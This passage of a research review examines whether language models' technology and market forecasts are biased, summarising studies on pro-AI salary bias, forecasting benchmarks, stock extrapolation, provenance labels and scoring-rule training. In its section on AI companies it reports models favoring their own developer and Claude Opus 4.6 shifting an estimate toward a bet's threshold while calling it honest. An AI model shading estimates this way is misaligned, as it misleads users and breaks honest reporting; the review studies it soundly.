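A model that reproduced the errors of commercial forecasts could still have a good overall calibration score. Suppose its probabilities on the 95 science and technology questions were all 20 points too high for the outcome that meant faster growth, and its other forecasts were perfectly calibrated. Those questions make up about 6% of the newer group, so the overall calibration error would be at most about 0.013.

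Poor calibration is not strong evidence for the claim either, since the score doesn't show whether forecasts were too high or too low. The KalshiBench data allow a rough check of direction for Claude Opus 4.5, the model that mostly used the scale correctly. It gave "yes" an average probability of about 44%, and 40% of the questions resolved "yes". But Nel did not label which answer to each question means faster growth, so the comparison can't show whether the model is optimistic about growth.

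Coding the 95 science and technology questions this way would clearly reveal a bias of 20 percentage points, but would probably not reveal one of 5 points. With Brier scores around 0.17, the average signed error would have a margin of error of about 8 points, even if the questions were independent.

Numeric forecasts would reveal more about bias, because an unbiased forecaster's median should be too high about half the time. With 21 numeric questions about growth, at least 16 medians would have to miss in the same direction for the result to be statistically significant. Metaculus's 21 questions cover many subjects, so they would provide even less evidence about technology.

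Even if models' forecasts were clearly biased toward growth, commercial text might not be the cause. Post-training could also produce the bias, as could optimistic text from people with nothing to sell.

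## Whether models' technology estimates are too high or too low

Calibration scores don't show whether models expect too much or too little from technology. Several studies have measured the direction of models' errors on related questions, but their main results conflict. Models overestimated the salaries and degrees connected with AI, but predicted that scientific advances would come later than they did and seemed to underestimate the effects of machine-learning experiments. Part of the conflict comes from differences in which outcomes each study could count.

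### Higher estimates for AI jobs and degrees

Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether 11 models, none of which could search, favor AI over comparable alternatives. They first asked for lists of five recommendations, such as the best fields to study or the best startup ideas. AI appeared in 75% of the lists, and usually came first when it did. It was in 99% of the lists about studying and startups, but only 41% of those about investments. These figures measure how prominent AI is in models' advice, but they can't establish whether the advice is biased, because nobody knows what the right share would be. The questions also asked for the "top" or "most promising" options at the moment, which encourages fashionable answers.

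The next experiment compared the models' estimates with recorded salaries. It used 2,004 US job records from applications for H-1B visas, which let employers hire skilled foreign workers. Half of the jobs had AI-related titles, and the researchers matched them with other jobs in the same year, occupation, state, industry and pay level. The researchers gave the models each job's title, occupation, location, industry and year, and asked them to estimate its salary. On average, the estimates were 11.0% too high for the AI jobs and 3.5% too high for the others. All 11 models showed a gap, which ranged from 4.6 to 18.9 percentage points after adjustment for the matching.

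For 495 of the matched pairs, Trabelsi and colleagues also swapped the two job titles and left everything else unchanged. The AI title raised the models' salary estimates by 10.2%, but recorded salaries for the AI jobs in these pairs were only 2.7% higher. The title's effect on the estimates was therefore almost four times the recorded difference.

The swap is convincing evidence that an AI title raises a model's estimate. It is less clear that the raised estimate is wrong, because the recorded figure was the prevailing wage, the typical pay for an occupation in an area. Employers must pay H-1B workers at least this much and often pay more. The prevailing wage usually depends on the occupation, area and level of the job, and the researchers had matched the jobs on occupation, state and level. The records could therefore show little of any AI premium that employers were paying, and a model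 that correctly estimated AI engineers' pay would have looked biased. The visa records also contain the wage that each employer offered, which would be a better standard.

The third experiment avoids this problem because its outcome is a count. The models estimated how many degrees and certificates a US college program had awarded in a year between 2022 and 2024, given the type of institution and the previous year's number. Relative to the true counts, their estimates for AI programs were 28% higher than their estimates for matched programs in other computing fields, such as networking and cybersecurity. The margin of error is wide, from 13% to 46%, but the difference was in the same direction for all 11 models.

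Many of the counts were tiny, which makes the 28% sound larger than it is. In 209 of the 608 cases, the program had awarded nothing at all. To avoid dividing by zero, the researchers added one to both the estimate and the true count, and compared

$$\frac{1 + \text{estimate}}{1 + \text{true count}}.$$

Suppose an AI program and a networking program each awarded no degrees, and a model estimated 1.6 for the AI program and 1 for the networking program. The ratios would be 2.6 and 2, so the AI program's ratio would be 30% higher, although the estimates differ by 0.6 of a degree.

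When the previous year's number was available, the gap fell to 15% and was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045). This suggests that models rely on their general impression of AI most when they have little data. If the same is true of market estimates, they would be most inflated for markets with no published sales figures.

Salaries and degree counts are recorded quantities, not forecasts. A model that overestimates last year's AI degrees could still forecast next year's growth accurately if it were given the correct starting figure. Without that figure, its overestimate would also inflate any forecast built on it.

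Trabelsi and colleagues suggest several causes but tested none of them, including enthusiasm about AI in the training text, system prompts that identify the model as an AI assistant, training on human preferences, and machine-written text that later models learn from. They cite a study, *Where do LLMs learn to recommend AI?*, which they list as anonymous and under review. No public version is known as of December 2026. They report only one of its findings, that superlatives and references to the present make models recommend AI more often.

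### Predicted dates that were too late

*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found errors that seem to go the other way. Its benchmark, CUSP, is built from 4,760 scientific advances that became public between January 2024 and March 2026. Most came from the journals *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*, while the AI advances came from lists of popular papers and from benchmark records. In one task, six models read a description of an advance and predicted the month it would become public. The table covers advances that became public after each model's knowledge cutoff.

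| Model | Knowledge cutoff | Average error | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | 35.9 months late | 26 months late |
| Llama 3.3 | December 2023 | 4.9 months late | 4 months late |
| GPT-OSS | June 2024 | 25.6 months late | 12 months late |
| DeepSeek R1 | July 2024 | 15.7 months late | 10 months late |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | January 2025 | 12.6 months late | 13 months late |
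| GPT-5.4 | August 2025 | 9.5 months late | 6.5 months late |

Wu and colleagues conclude that models are too conservative about the timing of scientific progress. But CUSP contains only advances that had happened by March 2026, and that selection alone would make even a good forecaster's predicted dates look too late.

Suppose one of 120 advances will happen in each of the next 120 months, in an order nobody can predict. A sensible forecaster would predict the midpoint, about month 60, for all of them, and would be right on average. If researchers check after seven months, they will find seven advances, and the forecast will have been more than four years too late for every one. The other 113 advances, including all those for which the forecast was too early, won't be in the data.

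GPT-5.4 was in a similar position. Only seven months of advances came after its cutoff, so a prediction within that period could be at most about six months early, but it could be late by any amount. Wu and colleagues also report that always guessing the average date of the advances after a model's cutoff would have scored far better than the model itself (0.857 versus 0.270 for GPT-5.4, where 1 means the exact month). They take this as a sign that models favor certain dates. But the average date depends on when the researchers stopped collecting advances, which no forecaster could have known.

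Selection does not explain the differences between models. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 both have cutoffs before 2024, so both were tested on the whole period, yet GPT-4o's errors averaged 31 months more. At least one of them must have been poorly calibrated about timing. To find out which, researchers would need to include advances that had not yet happened.

CUSP comes closer to this with yes-or-no questions about whether an advance would happen by a given date. It mixed real findings with altered versions that had not happened. All six models scored close to chance and were overconfident, with calibration errors between 0.16 and 0.31. They erred in different directions, with GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 leaning toward "yes" and most of the others toward "no".

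One published example shows that a model's answers to the two kinds of question may have little in common. In December 2025, researchers reported a type of drug that strengthens morphine's pain relief in mice without worsening its side effects. GPT-5.4 predicted that this would not happen by then and gave November 2029 as the likely date. But it answered "yes" to an altered version in which the drug did not strengthen the pain relief. The altered claims change details of real findings, so they are not a sample of promised technologies that failed to arrive. Even so, GPT-5.4's tendency to answer "yes" is hard to reconcile with general pessimism about progress.

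A question about the future provides some evidence without this selection. In April 2026, the best score on OSWorld-Verified, a test of AI agents that operate a computer, was 79.6%. The researchers asked models when the score would reach 83%. It did so in May, earlier than every model had predicted. This fits Todd's finding that most human forecasters also underestimated AI progress. But this is only one question, and questions about events that happen quickly resolve first.

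### Underestimating large changes

Sorting forecasts by their outcomes can make a forecaster seem too cautious even when no outcomes are missing. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, had models propose changes to machine-learning programs, such as adding a second model and averaging the two sets of predictions. They ran each changed program and measured its score. Five recent models then predicted the results, and 269 of the changes had usable data.

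Bansal and colleagues fitted a line to each model's predicted changes as a function of the actual changes. A slope of 1 would mean that the predicted changes increased one-for-one with the actual changes. The slopes ranged from 0.21 to 0.61, and the researchers conclude that every model underestimates large changes.

However, even an ideal forecaster would have a slope below 1 unless the results were perfectly predictable. Part of every large change is luck, and a good forecaster doesn't predict luck. A fairer question is how large the changes were, on average, when a model predicted a change of a given size. That requires the slope of the opposite line, with actual changes as a function of predicted ones. If $b$ is the published slope and $R^2$ is the share of variation that the line accounts for, then

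$$\text{average actual change per unit predicted} = \frac{R^2}{b}.$$

A value of 1 means that predictions had the right size. Below 1, they were too large.

| Model | Published slope | $R^2$ | Actual change per unit predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.72 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.72 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.62 |

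By this measure, all five models overestimated the size of the changes. For example, when GPT-6 Astra predicted that a score would rise by 10 points, the fitted line implies an actual rise of about 7.

The models also showed little sign of general optimism about AI experiments. The researchers had asked for half of the changes to make the program worse, so the results went in both directions, and every model's fitted line passed close to zero. The models also didn't expect more from their own ideas than from other models' ideas.

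The same problem would affect a test of market forecasts. Models' forecasts will tend to look too low if the experimenter picks technologies that are now famous successes, such as the smartphone, and too high if the experimenter picks famous disappointments, such as the predicted 50 billion connected devices. For a fair test, the experimenter has to choose the technologies before anyone knows how they will turn out.

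### What OptimismBench measures

OptimismBench, a benchmark by Cho and Koshiyama, scores a model by how far the sum of its probabilities for success and failure is above or below 100%. This score can't by itself distinguish optimism from pessimism. In their own example, GPT-5.4 gave a student a 72% chance of passing an exam and a 20% chance of failing it. Both answers are encouraging, but they add up to 92%, so the score is −8, which counts as pessimistic.

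They also report the average probabilities of success and failure for six models, which allow a better measure of direction. Subtracting the probability of failure from 100 gives a second estimate of the probability of success, and the two estimates can then be averaged:

$$\text{implied chance of success} = \frac{P(\text{success}) + \bigl(100 - P(\text{failure})\bigr)}{2}.$$

| Model | P(success) | P(failure) | OptimismBench score | Implied chance of success |
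|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 57.3 | 55.8 | +13.1 | 50.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2 | 55.5 | +9.7 | 49.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8 | 56.4 | +6.1 | 46.7 |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8 | 51.2 | +5.0 | 51.3 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1 | 55.6 | +3.8 | 46.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4 | 48.9 | −7.7 | 47.3 |

The OptimismBench scores span about 21 points, but the implied chances of success span only 5. The models also rank differently on the two measures. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is the only one of the six that the benchmark classes as pessimistic, yet its implied chance of success is higher than that of two models classed as optimistic, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini Pro 3.1. The scenarios are invented, so nobody can say whether 46% or 51% is closer to the truth.

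Most models give somewhat too high a probability to whichever outcome the question names. This could easily affect a market forecast. A model might give a 55% chance that a market will pass 1 trillion dollars and, in a separate conversation, a 55% chance that it won't. Someone who asked only the first question might mistake the answer for optimism about growth, so a test should ask both.

Two related tests have the same weakness as the main score. All seven models had positive scores when they rated the importance of a scenario's opportunities and risks, but six had negative scores when they rated how strongly they would recommend acting and not acting. Cho and Koshiyama interpret this as optimism in one setting and caution in the other. But both tests use the same formula as the main score, so the models may have rated both opportunities and risks as important and recommended neither course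 strongly.

The benchmark also shows how much details in the prompt affect models' estimates. In scenarios that stated the odds, every model repeated them accurately. In the other scenarios, a single favorable sentence, such as a mention of the founder's ten years in the industry, raised two models' estimates by 13 to 15 points, and an unfavorable sentence lowered them by 7 to 10. Some of this is reasonable, since experience is evidence that a founder will succeed. But one upbeat sentence from a vendor might also have a large effect.

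The comparisons of base and post-trained models need the same caution as the scores, and they don't show that post-training makes models predict more growth. After post-training, scores fell for the Qwen pairs and rose for the Llama pairs. They also rose by 53.5 points for Gemma 2 2B and fell by 2.8 points for Mistral Small. Some base models often failed to answer in the required format, so only 11% of the answers from Mistral's base model and about 60% of those from the two largest Llama base models were usable. Even where the answers are complete, a higher score could mean that the model gave more optimistic answers about success, more pessimistic answers about failure, or both.

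### Extrapolation from recent trends

Share prices are a cleaner test of whether models estimate too high or too low, because every share has a return whether or not the company succeeds. Markus' Academy's *ChatGPT's Stock Return Biases* summarizes a talk by the finance professor Clifton Green about experiments with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers chose 500 stocks at random from the last century and gave the models ten years of monthly returns for each. On average, the models forecast a return of about 2% for the next month, while the actual average was 1.12%. Compounded over a year, those rates would give returns of about 27% and 14%.

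The models also estimated a high value that the return had only a 10% chance of exceeding. These values were too low, although the corresponding low values were about right. The models therefore overestimated the average stock's return but underestimated how high returns could go. A model with the same biases might overestimate a typical new technology and still underestimate one as successful as the smartphone. Checking only whether its forecasts are too high on average would miss the second error.

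Extrapolation may explain part of the optimism. In another experiment, GPT-4o saw the recent weekly returns of several stocks and ranked the stocks by expected performance. It strongly favored those that had just risen, especially in the most recent week. Short-term returns tend to reverse slightly, so this made its rankings worse. Human forecasters make the same mistake, but they react more to bad returns than to good ones, while GPT-4o reacted somewhat more to good ones.

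GPT-4o also extrapolated from simulated returns. These stocks never existed, so neither memory nor promotional text about the company can explain this result. The effect persisted when the researchers replaced returns with changes in cash flow, which suggests a general tendency to continue trends. Warning the models about the bias, or telling them to use a statistical model, removed at most a third of it. Green suggested that removing the rest would require finetuning.

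A model's own extrapolation can be hard to distinguish from an inherited forecast, because commercial forecasts are often extrapolations too. For example, MarkNtel's figure for the AI market in 2030 compounds a recent market size at a fixed growth rate. A model that knew the market's recent size and growth rate could reach almost the same figure without having seen MarkNtel's press release.

Forecasts of AI jobs would be a natural place to look for the same habit in a technology market. Osborn, Valecha and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Forecasts AI Jobs*, gave GPT-4o mini and two Llama 3.1 models past job figures and asked them to continue the series. The researchers compared the models with a moving average, which predicts that the next value will equal the average of the last three. When they asked GPT-4o mini to continue the series directly, the results were mixed:

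| Series | GPT-4o mini, average squared error | Moving average, average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| US job postings, yearly, 2024–2025 | 821 | 1,525 |
| US job postings, quarterly, 2024–2025 | 1,206 | 526 |
| AI-related jobs worldwide, 2023–2024 | 1,881 | 2,572 |
| AI-related jobs worldwide, 2020–2024 | 838 | 1,537 |

The figures for AI-related jobs came from a World Economic Forum report and partly overlap with the models' training data. Osborn and colleagues suspect this overlap is why errors were lower over the longer period, when one would expect them to be higher.

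Squared errors discard the sign, so these results can't show whether the models expected too many AI jobs or too few. One result reveals a direction, but it means little. When the researchers asked GPT-4o mini for growth multipliers instead of values, its average squared error on the quarterly series was about 2 × 10²⁹, so at least one forecast must have been too high by hundreds of trillions of index points. The most likely explanation is that the model wrote something like 105 where the prompt called for 1.05, and the error compounded over eight quarters.

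Osborn and colleagues also tried prompts that gave the model a role. The "AI Researcher" prompt included an instruction to "discount hype lacking replication". For AI-related jobs in 2023 and 2024, this role had an average squared error of 1,922, compared with 1,496 for a general economic analyst. If hype had been the main source of error, the instruction should have reduced it. But the roles differed in many other ways, so this is only weak evidence against that explanation.

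### Questions about AI companies

Models' estimates can also depend on which company a question mentions. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) had users ask for the probability that the AI bubble would pop within five years. Each user mentioned a possible investment in one of six companies, such as Anthropic, Google or OpenAI. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the user mentioned Anthropic, their developer. GPT models showed no preference for OpenAI, and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed a slight bias against Google.

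A company's name could be relevant to that question if the model took it to be about the investment. The second test ruled out this explanation. The user quoted a tweet arguing that language models would not lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), and asked how likely it was that any company would reach AGI with them. The tweet ended by tagging one AI company, which should not have affected the answer. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 still gave higher probabilities when the tweet tagged Anthropic, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave lower ones when it tagged Google.

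Web text is an unlikely cause of this pattern because the preference depended on who had made the model. Developers draw on much of the same web, so enthusiastic pages about AI companies would probably have led models from different developers to favor the same companies. Post-training, which teaches a model which company made it and how to behave, is a more plausible cause, although Betley and colleagues did not test this.

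Another of their experiments shows how easily a rough estimate can move. They asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes, and mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold. In one case, the estimate had to be below 40 million. Claude Opus 4.6 first estimated 54 million, then revised its assumptions several times and settled on 36 million, while its summarized reasoning repeatedly described the estimate as honest. Across the questions, the bias was largest in some Claude Opus models and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and much smaller in GPT-5.6.

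Market forecasts also depend on uncertain assumptions, such as how many people will buy a product and how much they will pay. A model could reach almost any figure by adjusting each assumption a little. A test for inherited forecasts should therefore avoid mentioning investments, employers or AI companies, which might change the answer for reasons unrelated to the training text.

### Telling the possible causes apart

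An estimate that is too high could come from commercial text, general enthusiasm in the press, extrapolation or post-training. Outdated knowledge is more likely to make estimates of a growing quantity too low. Each cause predicts a somewhat different pattern:

| Possible cause | Pattern it predicts |
|---|---|
| Commercial text | Errors match those of vendors' forecasts market by market, and are largest where vendors wrote most of the text |
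| General enthusiasm | Estimates are too high for anything with a fashionable label, including quantities that vendors never forecast |
| Extrapolation | Estimates are too high when growth slows and too low when it speeds up, even for unlabeled or simulated data |
| Post-training | Errors change between the base model and the assistant, and differ between developers |
| Outdated knowledge | Estimates are too low for growing quantities, and improve when the prompt supplies current figures |

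The salary and degree experiments fit the general-enthusiasm explanation best, since market forecasts rarely mention how many degrees a college will award. But commercial text could also contribute, because companies that sell AI courses have an obvious reason to advertise high AI salaries, and a model could learn from those pages as well as from news stories. The job-title swap can't separate the effects of these two sources.

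The stock experiments are the strongest evidence for any single cause, because they used simulated data, so neither commercial text nor press enthusiasm about a particular company can explain the results. They show that models extrapolate, but not how much extrapolation contributes to the models' technology forecasts.

Outdated knowledge does not explain well the late dates models predicted in CUSP. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 have cutoffs only two months apart, but GPT-4o's average error was seven times as large. In a separate CUSP experiment with search results, those from before GPT-5.4's cutoff raised its date score by only 0.07, while unrestricted search raised it by another 0.44. The larger gain doesn't show how much current background knowledge would help, because unrestricted search could also return the paper that announced the advance.

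The most useful prediction of the commercial-text explanation is that models should overestimate connected devices but not AI progress, as the published forecasts did. Their answers to the OSWorld question fit the AI part of that prediction, but outdated knowledge could also explain them. Nobody appears to have tested the same models on both topics.

Comparing base models with assistants can help separate the effects of pretraining from those of post-training, though which stage is responsible seems to depend on the bias. *It's the humans, not the data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) compared seven pairs of base and post-trained models and traced their geopolitical bias to post-training. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) found that both stages contributed to bias in Olmo 3 7B. The model's overall bias measure was 17.8% after pretraining, roughly doubled after training on example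 answers, and reached 51.5% after the remaining stages.

Even a bias that first appears in post-training may have begun in web text. Developers often guide post-training with a reward model, which scores the assistant's answers and is usually built from a pretrained model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that reward models built from Llama favored words related to agency, such as achievement, while those built from Gemma favored words related to communion, such as connection with others. The pretrained models already had the same leanings. A reward model could similarly learn from web text to give optimistic technology forecasts higher scores. An assistant trained on those scores would then show a bias that its own base model did not have.

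One experiment could separate several of these causes. An experimenter would remove the names and dates from real sales figures for several technologies, ask a model to continue each series, and then ask again with the names restored. Suppose actual sales of a product reach 30 million units, but the model forecasts 36 million when the product is unnamed and 45 million when told it is a smart thermostat. The unnamed forecast is 20% too high, which suggests an extrapolation error. Adding the name raises the forecast by another 25%, which must come from something the model has learned about thermostats.

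To test whether commercial text raised the forecasts, the experimenter would compare technologies whose vendors had been much too optimistic with technologies whose vendors had been about right or too cautious. If fashionable names raised the forecasts equally in both groups, general enthusiasm would be the better explanation. If they raised forecasts mainly where vendors had exaggerated, that would support the claim that models inherit vendors' optimism, provided the groups were otherwise similar, for example in the amount of press coverage. Running the test on base models as well as assistants would show whether the effect was present before post-training.

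## Training methods that could teach models to use provenance

Developers usually discard each page's web address before pretraining and keep only its text. The model then has little except style from which to infer whether a vendor, a journalist or a statistics office wrote the page. Developers could easily restore the address, because Common Crawl records it. Ahdritz and Kleiman suggest labeled pretraining as one possible way to improve how models handle sources.

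### Putting the web address before each document

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, tested metadata conditioning, which means pretraining with a label before each document. Their method, MeCo, has two stages:

1. For the first 90% of training, each document follows its domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org. The model reads the name, but the training loss covers only the document.
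2. For the last 10%, the documents have no labels, so the model learns to work without them.

The second stage is necessary. A model that saw labels throughout training averaged 50.3% on ten tests of knowledge and reasoning when the labels were missing, while a normally trained model averaged 55.7%. MeCo averaged 56.7%, the same as a normally trained model given 50% more text. All of these models had 1.6 billion parameters.

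Labeling text with its source's address could reduce inherited errors in two ways. A model might learn which addresses come before reliable text, as Krasheninnikov and colleagues' models did with random tags, and discount claims from other sources. Or it might repeat a vendor's figures only when the vendor's address is present, without learning whether they are reliable. In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, telling a model to pretend had a similar effect, confining false claims to a role.

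Gao, Wettig and colleagues offer two similar explanations for MeCo's better scores. The model may learn to prioritize useful sources, or it may organize the text better without learning which sources are good. They replaced every domain name with a random string and got the same average score, so the improvement did not depend on what the names mean. The model could still have learned to discount unreliable sources, because it can associate even a random string with unreliable text.

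The labels also affect answers. Without worked examples in the prompt, the MeCo model answered 54.7% of common-sense questions correctly. Adding the address of the trivia site Fact Monster to the prompt raised this to 60.9%, and adding the address of 4chan lowered it to 53.6%.

### Which labels help

Two follow-up studies trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web text. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi, 2025) compared full web addresses, quality scores, and labels for topic and format. Only the addresses sped up training. *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) then tested finer labels and placed labels after the text, where the model had to predict them. The table gives average scores on nine tasks; normal training averaged 46.7.

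| Label | Before the text | After the text |
|---|---|---|
| Full web address | 47.7 | 46.8 |
| Quality score, 3 levels | 46.6 | 47.1 |
| Quality score, two digits | 47.3 | 46.8 |
| Topic and format, fixed categories | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Topic and format, free description | 47.3 | 47.3 |

Models trained with the web address or the two-digit quality score before the text matched normal training after 60 billion tokens instead of 100 billion. Of the labels placed after the text, the best saved about 20% of the tokens.

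The gains are small and depend on the test. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, web addresses raised the average score by 1.1 points when the prompt contained five worked examples, but by only 0.2 points when it contained none. MeCo did no better than normal training in that study, possibly because the data and tests were different. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found a related pattern with artificial languages: models trained with labels were worse at identifying the kind of text from a short prompt, but caught up when the prompt was longer. The same weakness could affect short questions such as "How big will the AI market be in 2030?"

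The labels that sped up training do not measure accuracy either. The quality score rates how educational a page is, so a tidy market-research summary could score well. Placing the label after the text trains a model to recognize the kind of document it has read, but models can already recognize weak sources and often use them anyway. In the experiment with random tags, the discount also weakened or disappeared when the tag came last.

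These studies mainly measure training efficiency and task scores. Their probes of the models' internal activity also found clearer traces of a document's author and quality after training with web addresses. None of the studies tests whether a model is less likely to treat a false claim as true when the claim came from an unreliable site.

The closest measure is MeCo's score on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that often lead models to repeat common misconceptions. MeCo scored 38.5%, compared with 35.2% for normal training. But normal training on 50% more text scored 37.8%, as did training on more strictly filtered text, so the labels may have helped no more than extra text or stricter filtering. A direct test would put similar false claims under reliable and unreliable addresses, then ask the model about both sets of claims without a label.

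### Why a squared-error reward favors honest probabilities

Provenance labels let a model learn which sources are reliable, but pretraining still rewards it for predicting text from the unreliable ones. Rewarding accurate forecasts would encourage it to discount those sources.

Suppose an event has a true probability $q$ and a forecaster reports $p$. The expected Brier score is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

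The last term does not depend on the report, and $(p-q)^2$ is zero only when $p = q$. The forecaster therefore does best by reporting the true probability, or the best available estimate of it.

In the earlier example of an invented publisher, three of the ten outcomes were more than half of what the publisher had forecast. Someone who knows that record should put the chance that the next outcome will be more than half of its forecast at 30%, which gives an expected penalty of 0.21. Someone who trusts the publisher and puts the chance at 90% has an expected penalty of 0.57.

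A reward that counts only correct answers does not train a model to state its confidence accurately, because a correct "no" gets the same reward at 70% confidence as at 100%. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained models on questions such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister. Rewarding only correct answers made calibration so poor that the model would have scored better by giving every answer a confidence of zero.

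Rewarding only the Brier score led the model to answer "Unknown" about 40% of the time, because a correct guess with low confidence earned almost nothing. Adding a reward for correctness cut this to about 4% and worked best overall. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) had already combined the two rewards this way, and notes that among calibrated answers, the one most likely to be correct earns the highest expected reward.

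### Training on resolved questions

Researchers usually train forecasting models on events that have already happened but should not appear in the model's earlier training data. They give the model a question and some news articles from before a chosen date. The model writes several answers, each ending in a probability, and the outcome determines each answer's reward. Training then makes the answers with above-average rewards for the group more likely.

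The standard algorithm also divides each answer's difference from the group's average reward by the spread of rewards in the group, which can undo the benefit of a reward for honest forecasts. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) found that a model trained with this division gave probabilities below 10% or above 90% in 39.3% of its forecasts, compared with 7.9% without it.

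Suppose an event has an 80% chance and the model writes two answers, 80% and 90%. The 90% answer scores slightly better when the event happens and much worse when it doesn't, so its average penalty is higher (0.170 versus 0.160). After the division, wins and losses all count the same, so training favors the 90% answer because it scores better eight times out of ten.

Three studies that left out the division report calibration before and after training:

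| Study and model | Test questions | Reward | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning*, 14 billion parameters | 1,265 from Polymarket | Brier | 0.089 → 0.062 | 0.215 → 0.190 |
| *Future-as-Label*, Qwen3-32B | 293 from Metaculus | Logarithmic | 0.218 → 0.104 | 0.247 → 0.179 |
| *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, GPT-OSS-120B | 965 generated from news | Brier | 0.110 → 0.057 | 0.186 → 0.165 |
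| The same | The same | Logarithmic | 0.110 → 0.043 | 0.186 → 0.165 |

The second row comes from *Future-as-Label* and the last two from *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, both by Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026). The logarithmic reward also favors honest probabilities, but it penalizes confident errors more heavily. The Polymarket result combines seven forecasts per question, which probably accounts for some of the improvement. The market was still more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.151.

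All three studies involve Lightning Rod Labs, which uses its proprietary software to generate training questions and so has a stake in the method. But Chandak and colleagues, who work mainly at research institutes in Tübingen, also found better calibration, and the improvement carried over to tests of factual and scientific knowledge that contained no forecasts.

Some of the improvement may come from the models learning that most things in the news do not happen by the deadline. Only 27.0% of the training questions and 28.5% of the test questions in the GPT-OSS study resolved "yes", so learning this could improve a model's calibration, and the trained models did give low probabilities more often. That can't explain all of the improvement, because the model trained with the Brier reward also got better at ranking likely events above unlikely ones. Its score for this rose from 0.725 to 0.751,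 where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### Whether the reward can teach a source discount

Rewarding accuracy could teach a model to discount some sources if it sees the sources' names before answering and if discounting them improves its forecasts. The GPT-OSS study met the first condition, since its prompts included each article's publisher and date. The prompts also included an instruction to treat predictions and projections "as evidence to weigh, not ground truth". If one of those publishers had regularly exaggerated, answers that adjusted its figures downward would have received higher rewards.

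However, the reward depends only on the final probability, so it would also reinforce doubting every ambitious claim, regardless of who made it. When about 70% of questions resolve "no", that habit increases the average reward. A model with this habit would seem less susceptible to hype even if it had learned nothing about sources.

*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* splits the improvement into changes in bias, information and noise (random variation), which could help distinguish these explanations. General doubt would mostly reduce bias, meaning probabilities that are too high or too low on average. A discount that differs between publishers would add information, meaning a better match between forecasts and outcomes. The Brier reward produced the largest gain in information, which is encouraging, but the model could have extracted that information from anything in the articles.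 A better test would change only the publisher's name.

Su, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents*, ran a test of this kind on fact-checking. Each piece of evidence had a trust label such as "high" or "low", and the researchers swapped those two labels without changing the text. An 8-billion-parameter model changed 10.5% of its confident verdicts before training and 15.0% after training with a reward for correct verdicts. Most of the changes were to or from "not enough information", and outright reversals became rarer after training. Training made little difference in a 4-billion-parameter model.

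The reward was not based on trust, but every training claim with a low-trust source was false, which may have taught the larger model to rely more on the labels. Su and colleagues treat this reliance as a fault because the evidence itself had not changed. But when a market forecast is given without support, the publisher's record is much of the evidence, so relying on source labels could be useful. The result suggests that outcome rewards can teach models to do this, but also that models may learn accidental patterns from a few hundred questions.

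### Finetuning against extrapolation

If a model's technology forecasts are too high because it extends recent trends, teaching it about sources will not correct them. *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) addressed extrapolation directly by training Qwen3-32B on examples of better forecasts.

Their first experiment used simulated series in which each value was a fraction $\rho$ of the previous one plus random noise. The model saw 40 values and forecast the next two. To measure overreaction, the researchers checked whether the model's forecasts tended to be too high after it had revised them upward. A negative coefficient means overreaction, and zero means no such tendency. The original model's coefficients ranged from −0.456 when $\rho = 0$ to −0.260 when $\rho = 1$.

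After finetuning on about 30,000 examples whose answers were the mathematically best forecasts, the model's coefficients on new series shrank to between −0.073 and −0.003, and none differed significantly from zero. Telling the original model to be a "sophisticated rational investor" had almost no effect, and warning it about extrapolation only partly reduced the problem.

Finetuning corrected one-step forecasts more than two-step forecasts, which matters because technology forecasts often look many steps ahead. When $\rho = 0$, the series is pure noise around zero, so the best forecast is always zero. Finetuning cut the standard deviation of the one-step forecasts from 18.9 to 4.0, but it cut that of the two-step forecasts only from 21.2 to 12.1. The average two-step forecast also moved further from zero, from 3.0 to 6.0.

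The second experiment used monthly returns for companies in the S&P 500 share index, without names or dates. The researchers trained the model on actual returns from 2001 to 2011 and tested it on returns from 2016 to 2024.

| | Original model | Finetuned model | Actual returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of a 1-point higher return last month | +0.394 | −0.120 | −0.048 |
| Average monthly return | 1.1% | 2.9% | 1.1% |

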